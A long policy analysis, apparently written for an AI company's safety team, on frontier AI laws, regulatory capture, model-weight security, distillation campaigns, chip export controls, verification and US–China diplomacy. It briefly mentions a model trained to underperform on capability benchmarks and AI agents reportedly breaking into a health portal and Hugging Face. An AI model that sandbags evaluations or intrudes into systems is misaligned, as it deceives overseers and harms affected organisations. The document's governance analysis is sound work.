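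| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, by the same two measures | Much the same, but notice within 72 hours | A new office within the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026 | Frontier developers | Annual independent audits of compliance, from 2028 | Independent auditors |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers who offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports; following the code is one way to comply | The European Commission's AI Office |

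The Illinois audits, which Tam describes in *United States*, are the largest change from California's approach because an auditor may notice that a company isn't following its own framework. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

The maximum penalties differ enormously. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is about eleven minutes of revenue. California's fines will therefore deter such a company mainly through embarrassment, or by adding up over many violations.

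### Which developers fall outside

The compute and revenue thresholds exempt small companies, but they also exempt some developers that could cause great harm. The table applies these thresholds, including those in Anthropic's proposal, to five invented developers. Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.

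| Developer | California | EU | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 billion revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, $50 million revenue, $2 billion spent on research | Exempt from most duties | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient company: 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $800 million revenue | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
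| Small open-weight developer: 4 × 10²⁴ operations, $300 million spent on research | Exempt | Exempt, unless the Commission designates its model | Exempt |
| Criminals running a stolen model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The start-up's exemption in California is the strangest of these, because a company with generous investors and few customers can train a model as powerful as anyone's and has less reputation to lose. Anthropic's spending test would cover such a company.

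The small open-weight developer is a realistic case. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, competed with leading American models of the time, but its estimated training compute was about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training operations is six times the product of those two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

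Better training methods will let more developers train capable models with less computing power than the thresholds. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. In three years it would take about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below every threshold in the table. Anthropic therefore suggests that the law may eventually need thresholds based on what a model can do. A safety team can help design these, since it already measures capabilities for its own framework.

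### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should be able to block dangerous models. Amodei went further on 30 November, proposing five principles for federal legislation. The table draws on InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

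| Principle | What the law would require | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report on the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as releasing it | Who judges whether a report is good enough |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed private testers, with power to block a model | Whether the testers can keep up |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with employee-like access | How to protect trade secrets without hiding risks |
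| A speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build later ones | Which research counts |
| Pacing | No training or deployment above set capability levels unless safeguards improve to match | Where to set the levels |

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they complied with the rules. Zvi agrees with both points but doubts that the risk reports and tests would have any "teeth".

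Under Anthropic's June proposal, the independent evaluator would see the full risk report, question the company and publish its own view of the risk. To prevent companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random in important cases. An agency could ban further releases if the evaluation was missing, biased or rushed, or if it found a significant risk of catastrophe.

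The system could still fail if testers can't keep up with releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the government's testing centre, must evaluate each model before release but can't block it. If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. Suppose five companies each release a model every two months, or 30 a year in total, and one CAISI team needs three weeks per model. The team could test about 17 a year, so about 13 would be released untested. A second team would be enough unless releases became more frequent.

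The speed limit needs strong enforcement because breaking it could be very profitable. In an earlier example, company B gained $400 million for every month that it secretly trained a forbidden model. If skipping a 60-day wait were worth as much per month, B would gain $800 million. One leading bill in Congress would cap the fine for a violation at $1 million a day, or $60 million over the whole wait. Enforcing the wait would take much larger fines or a regulator able to shut off the model.

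The principles have critics on both sides. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down isn't enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligence. Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who fears that incumbents will write the rules, also complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would hold this power. Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses this complaint by suggesting that the agency should have to go to court for its remedies and act only on listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk.

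### Hassabis's standards body

Earlier in 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a different proposal for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, which polices stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* and Hindustan Times' *Future is not yet written*.

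The body would use a regularly updated set of benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily submit those models up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking ability, biological risk and attempts to evade safeguards. If the tests proved reliable, developers could sell only models that passed them in the United States. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

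Defining the frontier by benchmarks would cover efficient developers that a computing threshold misses, though a developer could train its model to underperform on those benchmarks. A thirty-day review would probably have been long enough to find company A's fault, but not to repair it. Because the review would come just before release, it would not prevent accidents during internal testing.

The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would reportedly lack the government oversight that made the nuclear institute effective. A government regulator also oversees FINRA, which most American stockbrokers must join by law. If the AI companies launch their body without government oversight or mandatory membership, careless developers can stay out of it.

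### Prospects in Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. President Trump opposes binding limits, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which means winning over eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

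In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks four Republican senators could be persuaded, but that it would be hard to get enough votes to override a veto without weakening the bill. He expects more from popular single measures, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft, and from adding AI rules to bills that Congress must pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the veto threat because it makes lighter rules more likely.

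The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the bill closest to the existing state laws. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order could have stopped OpenAI's hacking tests in July only if someone had noticed the danger and considered it catastrophic.

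The main dispute is over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Technology companies want one national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026)). The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress shouldn't pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

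Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI that helps build its successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. If he withdraws, the bill may become safer but less likely to survive a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in December on which ideas a final law would contain. A safety team should therefore keep supplying evidence to the states, whose laws will probably bind company B first.

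### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs but raises its rivals' costs more.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. The next month Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that people were using dubious studies to scare legislators into regulating open models out of existence. Both men had an interest in the matter, since Sacks was a technology investor and Meta published open-weight models. But Anthropic has an interest too, and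 the critics' interests don't determine whether their argument is correct.

A well-meant rule can favour large companies even if they didn't write it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites before and after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. The sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15%, mostly dropping smaller ones, and the market became about 17% more concentrated. Compliance costs can also favour large companies. A $5 million audit takes 1% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $500 million, but 0.01% if it is $50 billion.

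Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academics whose models aren't at the frontier. These exemptions work well for most small companies, but less well for a newcomer that hopes to reach the frontier or for developers of open-weight models. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require covered companies to be able to shut their systems down. Developers can't withdraw weights they have published, so those covered by the act might have to stop publishing them. That restriction could be justified for a model that helps to make biological weapons, but for a harmless model it would only protect companies that sell closed models.

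Another answer is that Anthropic has asked for rules stricter than its own practice. In 2025 it wanted the law to require disclosures it already made, which put little burden on it. In November 2026 it asked for a wait of 60 to 90 days, while its own wait is 14 days. The longer wait would burden the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models to use for research.

### Telling a safety rule from a barrier to entry

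A rule's effects are better evidence than its backers' motives of whether it is a good safety rule or a barrier to entry. One test is to imagine a newcomer with a harmless model and a large company that backs the rule but has just trained a dangerous model. A good safety rule places little burden on the newcomer and stops the large company, while a barrier to entry does the reverse.

| Rule | Newcomer with a harmless model | Backer with a dangerous model |
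|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Pays almost nothing below the thresholds | Must disclose the risk but can still release |
| A 60–90 day wait | Pays nothing if the rule covers only models that advance the frontier | Has to wait before using the model to build others, but can release it |
| Hassabis's review, once compulsory | Pays nothing unless its model is frontier-class | Can't sell the model in the United States if it fails |
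| Jayapal's federal charters | Needs a charter before it can operate | Needs federal approval for a high-risk system |

Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan would require every AI company to obtain a charter, from Congress if it is worth $1 billion or more and otherwise from a new authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years and couldn't own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). The plan would badly hurt the largest companies, so it doesn't favor them, but it would also keep out harmless newcomers. SB 53, by contrast, would keep out almost no one, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous release.

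The results also depend on who runs the tests. Hassabis's review could become a barrier to newcomers if the leading companies chose benchmarks that suited their own models, or if newcomers had to wait longer for an appointment. Both kinds of abuse would be easier to spot if the tests were published and newcomers could run them on their own models before applying.

Company A's safety team can apply the same check to any rule the company supports. It should work out which of the company's last few models the rule would have delayed, changed or blocked. If the rule would have affected none of them, it might still restrain company B, but A's policy staff should expect accusations of regulatory capture and be ready to show what B would have had to do differently.

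## Reaching developers that domestic law does not bind

American law barely constrains a state project in another country, and a criminal group running a stolen model will ignore the law. Company A's safety team can't inspect either of them. But many such developers rely on work that companies like A have already done, so the team can start by making sure that A doesn't supply them.

### How capability leaks from a careful company

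A less careful developer can steal company A's weights, train its own model on A's answers, hire people who know A's methods, or read what A publishes. Theft is the worst of these because the thief gets the complete model at once and can train away its refusals. A theft could end A's lead immediately, whereas a six-week delay uses up only part of it.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. They defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

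| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking agency, in its routine work | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same agency, when the target is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

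Nevo and colleagues expected that a company would need its government's help to reach level 5. They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people handle them. Limiting how fast data can leave also helps. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in just over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than 11 days if the company capped transfers at one megabyte per second.

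The safety team can work out which abilities would be dangerous if the model were stolen and recommend a security level before training starts. Security engineers have to put that security in place, and leadership has to accept that it will slow everyone's work.

A company can lock up files more easily than it can control what people remember. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers for the benefit of Chinese companies. But an engineer who simply takes a job elsewhere breaks no law, and California doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid it. The main protection is to tell fewer people each secret. This can hurt safety work, because testers who don't know how a model works may miss its faults.

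### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Companies often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a leak when a rival secretly distills another company's model. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare.

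In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of carrying out 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
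| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with requests from people using certain coding tools |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' sessions through Claude |

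The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Alibaba's total also overlaps with the June figure. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models so that it could harvest the conversations.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusation a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". The six companies had not replied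 to a request for comment when the article appeared.

In June, the Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". American companies are open to the charge of hypocrisy. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American*, and many people accuse American developers of training on their work without permission.

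The accusations may still be true. Outsiders can't check most of them, because the evidence is in Anthropic's private account records, and Anthropic gains if the government punishes its competitors. But the security agencies made similar claims about five of the seven companies Anthropic named. Anthropic also says that a copied model doesn't keep the original's safeguards, which is the most important issue for a safety team. Its experiments suggest that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the copied conversations hardly mention those subjects. The agencies say Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3. When government testers asked Kimi K3 for hacking help, its safeguards blocked nothing. That fits Anthropic's claim, though Moonshot could have added safeguards of its own and evidently didn't.

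None of these disclosures measures how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

### Making distillation harder

Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in China, so a grey market supplies them. Resellers open accounts in bulk, forward requests through servers abroad and charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. If Anthropic requires an in-person identity check, they may recruit someone in a poor country to complete it. Students, programmers and hobbyists fund most of this market, and resellers can also sell their customers' conversations to AI developers. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, therefore expects American countermeasures to have little effect.

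A single account may not look suspicious. When Alibaba's activity peaked, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, and an ordinary programmer's AI agent can make hundreds a day. Anthropic therefore tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation and ban them together.

The security agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of those accounts but also flags 1% of the others. Only about 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers, so most of the accounts given worse answers would belong to honest customers. A safety team should object to altering answers if anyone might rely on them for medicine or engineering.

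Z.ai's behaviour shows why one company's defences aren't enough. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking ability but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. If company A's team sees a developer switch targets like this, it should warn the next target.

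Some defences against copying a model also make outside safety work harder. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful than the full reasoning both for training a copy and for independent researchers looking for signs of deception. A company can give trusted evaluators the full reasoning under contract, though that leaves out researchers it doesn't know.

The safety team can train small models on the outputs of its company's models to find out which abilities are easiest to copy, but it can't get back conversations that a reseller has already sold.

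### What publication gives away

Developers that company A would refuse to sell to can still read its published papers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that publishing does more good when attackers already have the information or couldn't use it, and when defenders can easily fix the problem. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can fix every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

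Anthropic's September report involved this trade-off. It explains how Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered reasoning that Anthropic had tried to hide, and Anthropic published it while still strengthening its defences. Other distillers could now try the same method. But at least two companies already knew it, and any developer that hid its models' reasoning in a similar way needed to know about it. Publishing was probably right, provided that Anthropic had privately warned those developers first.

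Deciding whether to share research is harder when it concerns controlling AI, because it could also help a repressive government. But if that government lost control of a powerful AI, people everywhere would be in danger. American officials faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that rivals can share simple safety ideas this way, while complicated ones require specialists to work side by side, which risks exposing secrets.

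Even a hostile developer has reason to avoid an accident, so a team can still publish its misalignment tests, but it should withhold the settings of its misuse detectors.

### Why states control chips

Governments can control computing power more easily than ideas. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are easy to count, sellers can refuse to supply them, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Large data centers are also hard to hide, because one with 100,000 advanced chips needs about 140 megawatts, including cooling, as much as a small city.

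Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send the most powerful AI chips to China, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The government can loosen this rule at any time. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, with 25% going to the United States (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). By late November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 in China and had told investors not to expect any revenue from the country.

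A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November requires a licence before certain overseas data centres can supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes three stricter measures that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The measures were not yet law. The Senate has separately passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

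| Bill | What it would do | What a Chinese developer could still use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese use of such chips abroad | Older, smuggled or Chinese-made chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported chips to have location tracking or inventory checks | Untracked chips that are already abroad |
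| Match Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking tools by ASML and others, and require permission to service restricted ones | Machines already in Chinese factories |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines from their reports | Chips from smugglers nobody reports |

Tracking can work by timing a chip's replies. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the question, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine.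 A chip that stops replying may have been smuggled or switched off, so someone has to check in person.

Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be impossible. Shortly before the bills advanced, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use software that can locate its chips for government audits.

### Smuggling, substitution and efficiency

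Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

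If all 140,000 chips were at one site, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second and doing useful work 40% of the time, they could carry out 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about three weeks. The chips actually went to many buyers, and some were weaker than this. But a government that gathered one year's smuggled chips together could have enough for a dangerous project.

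Developers can also substitute Chinese chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system of 384 linked chips had almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system but used about four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so power use matters less than how many chips its factories can make. The Match Act targets those factories.

More efficient methods weaken the chip controls more slowly. American companies may have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year, a developer with a sixteenth as much as the leader could match today's leading models in about two and a half years. The leader would have better models by then, but a model that is dangerous today would still be dangerous. Just Security argues that China's gains in efficiency came from distilling American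 models as well as from engineering. A company that lets rivals distil its models therefore weakens the chip controls it may be lobbying for.

Chip controls can delay a determined state from building advanced AI, but they can't permanently prevent it. A safety team can't see where chips go, but it can tell officials how much computing power a dangerous ability takes and update the estimate as methods improve. It should also publish its reasoning, because officials may suspect a commercial motive, especially from Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently supported export restrictions.

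### Checking a limit on large training runs

If two states agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to provide it in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Both states would first register their large stocks of chips. Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would examine the fingerprints on a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a record of the training run behind each fingerprint. The inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the record was genuine. They could do this at the developer's site, on computers that both sides trust, so that the model stayed secret.

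A hidden site with 10,000 chips, each as fast as those in the smuggling example, would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. It would use roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. A site with 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days but would be much easier to find. Inspectors could enforce a high limit more easily than a low one, because a small run can fit into an ordinary-looking building.

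Some routes to a dangerous model would escape the check:

| What escapes | Why | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| One run split among many small sites | No site is large enough to register | Sales records and chip tracking |
| Further training of a finished model | It can take much less computing power than the original run | A separate, lower limit |
| A more efficient method | The same ability takes fewer operations | Lowering the limit regularly |
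| Distillation | Another company has already done the expensive work | Defences at that company |
| Running stolen weights | The thief doesn't need to train anything | Better security |

Company A's safety team could let inspectors try the method on one of its own training runs, then report what the inspectors missed. It could also estimate how much an existing model can improve with further training. The team can't make a foreign state register its chips, and China would learn little from evaluators embedded at American companies unless it trusted them.

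### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would take place by November. The two governments published almost identical texts, except that the American one used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

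In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were setting up a channel so that each could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Both the warnings and the exchanges were still mostly plans.

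Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two countries might use the channel if an AI agent broke into computers in either one. Australia says an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. Triolo said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. The United States has no such federal requirement, and even California's law might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

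OpenAI took five days to come forward after Hugging Face disclosed that attack. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government could have spent those days suspecting the American government.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage now. A warning channel would be useful even if they agreed on nothing else, because an accident that looks like an attack endangers both.

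A safety team can help by drafting a short incident notice that reveals no trade secrets, and by running drills to see how quickly the company could send one to its own government. The team shouldn't contact a foreign government without approval.

### Proposals for a treaty

Amodei warns that the understanding he wants with authoritarian governments will be hard to verify. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a much stricter draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require states to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, used about three times the training limit, so the treaty would forbid training models weaker than many already in use. It would also restrict research into more efficient training.

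A limit that low would leave a wide margin for error, which makes sense if one mistake could be fatal. Enforcing it would also take very intrusive inspections, since many universities and small companies have more than 16 such chips. States that think the danger is remote are unlikely to accept those inspections. Without them, a treaty may achieve little. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran a huge programme to develop such weapons.

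Narrower agreements may be easier to reach. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They couldn't commit their governments, but officials who later negotiate will need definitions and tests that experts on both sides accept. A safety team can contribute to such meetings with its company's permission, using material already cleared for publication.

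### Deterring a dangerous project by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. They expect that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. Knowing this should deter every state from trying. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want states to make it more stable by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack.

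The threat works only if carrying it out would be worth the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 if its rival's project succeeded and 1,000 in a war. If an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of starting a war, it prevents an expected loss of at most 50 but adds an expected loss of 100, so the state shouldn't attack even if it is certain that the project would otherwise succeed. If an attack had a 90% chance of stopping the project and only a 2% chance of starting a war, attacking would make sense once the state thought the project had more than a 22% chance of success.

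Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage would work. It isn't clear that cyberattacks could stop a large programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over activity that looks harmless, though they think war would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. States could also notice a project too late, or mistake a harmless one for a bid for dominance. Fear of attack would encourage every state to hide its data centres, which would also make inspections harder.

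Company A could also be a target, because a rival state may not care about A's precautions. A safety team can't make the threat credible and shouldn't help carry it out. It can tell officials which signs distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary research, and how often those signs would be wrong.

### Whether controls and race talk make cooperation harder

Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American talk of winning could provoke it to start. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Each side may take such statements as proof that the other is seeking dominance, and speed up in self-defence. Chip controls add to the suspicion, because Chinese officials can easily see them as an attempt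 to keep China weak, whatever American officials say about safety.

China has warned that it will respond with "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the White House's April accusation could complicate Trump's trip to Beijing. To avoid raising tensions, the administration held back in June from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, Uren reports.

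But pressure hasn't prevented all cooperation. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel less than three weeks after the security agencies' accusations, while the chip controls were in force. Supporters of the controls can also argue that China has little reason to negotiate while it thinks it can catch up, a belief that McGuire says complicates talks. Neither side can show what China would have done without the controls.

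The design of chip export controls probably affects whether China cooperates. Under a permanent ban, China has nothing to gain by cooperating. The United States could instead sell it some chips in return for tracking and inspections, and stop if China broke the terms. A safety team can help officials judge which chips they could safely offer. It can also avoid adding to talk of an AI race by describing a Chinese company's conduct without treating it as Chinese state policy.

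## Preparing for a less careful developer to arrive first

Suppose company B has ignored company A's test and refused to wait, and no law that applies to B would stop it. B has, or will soon have, a model that A's safety team considers dangerous. The team can still reduce the harm, but its next step depends on what B wants.

| | B would accept help | B denies the danger | B intends harm |
|---|---|---|---|
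| Whom A tells first | B's safety staff | B's safety staff and a government tester | Its own government, not B |
| What A offers B | Tests, repairs and perhaps staff | A test B can run in private, and a neutral party to repeat it | Nothing |
| What A withholds | Anything that would make B's model more capable | The same | Everything, including the fact that it has noticed |
| Who protects the likely targets | B delays while they fix their systems | They prepare without B's cooperation | They prepare, while security agencies act against B |
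| How failure shows | B takes the help and releases the fault on the original date | B sees the bad result and changes nothing | The attack comes before anyone has warned the targets |

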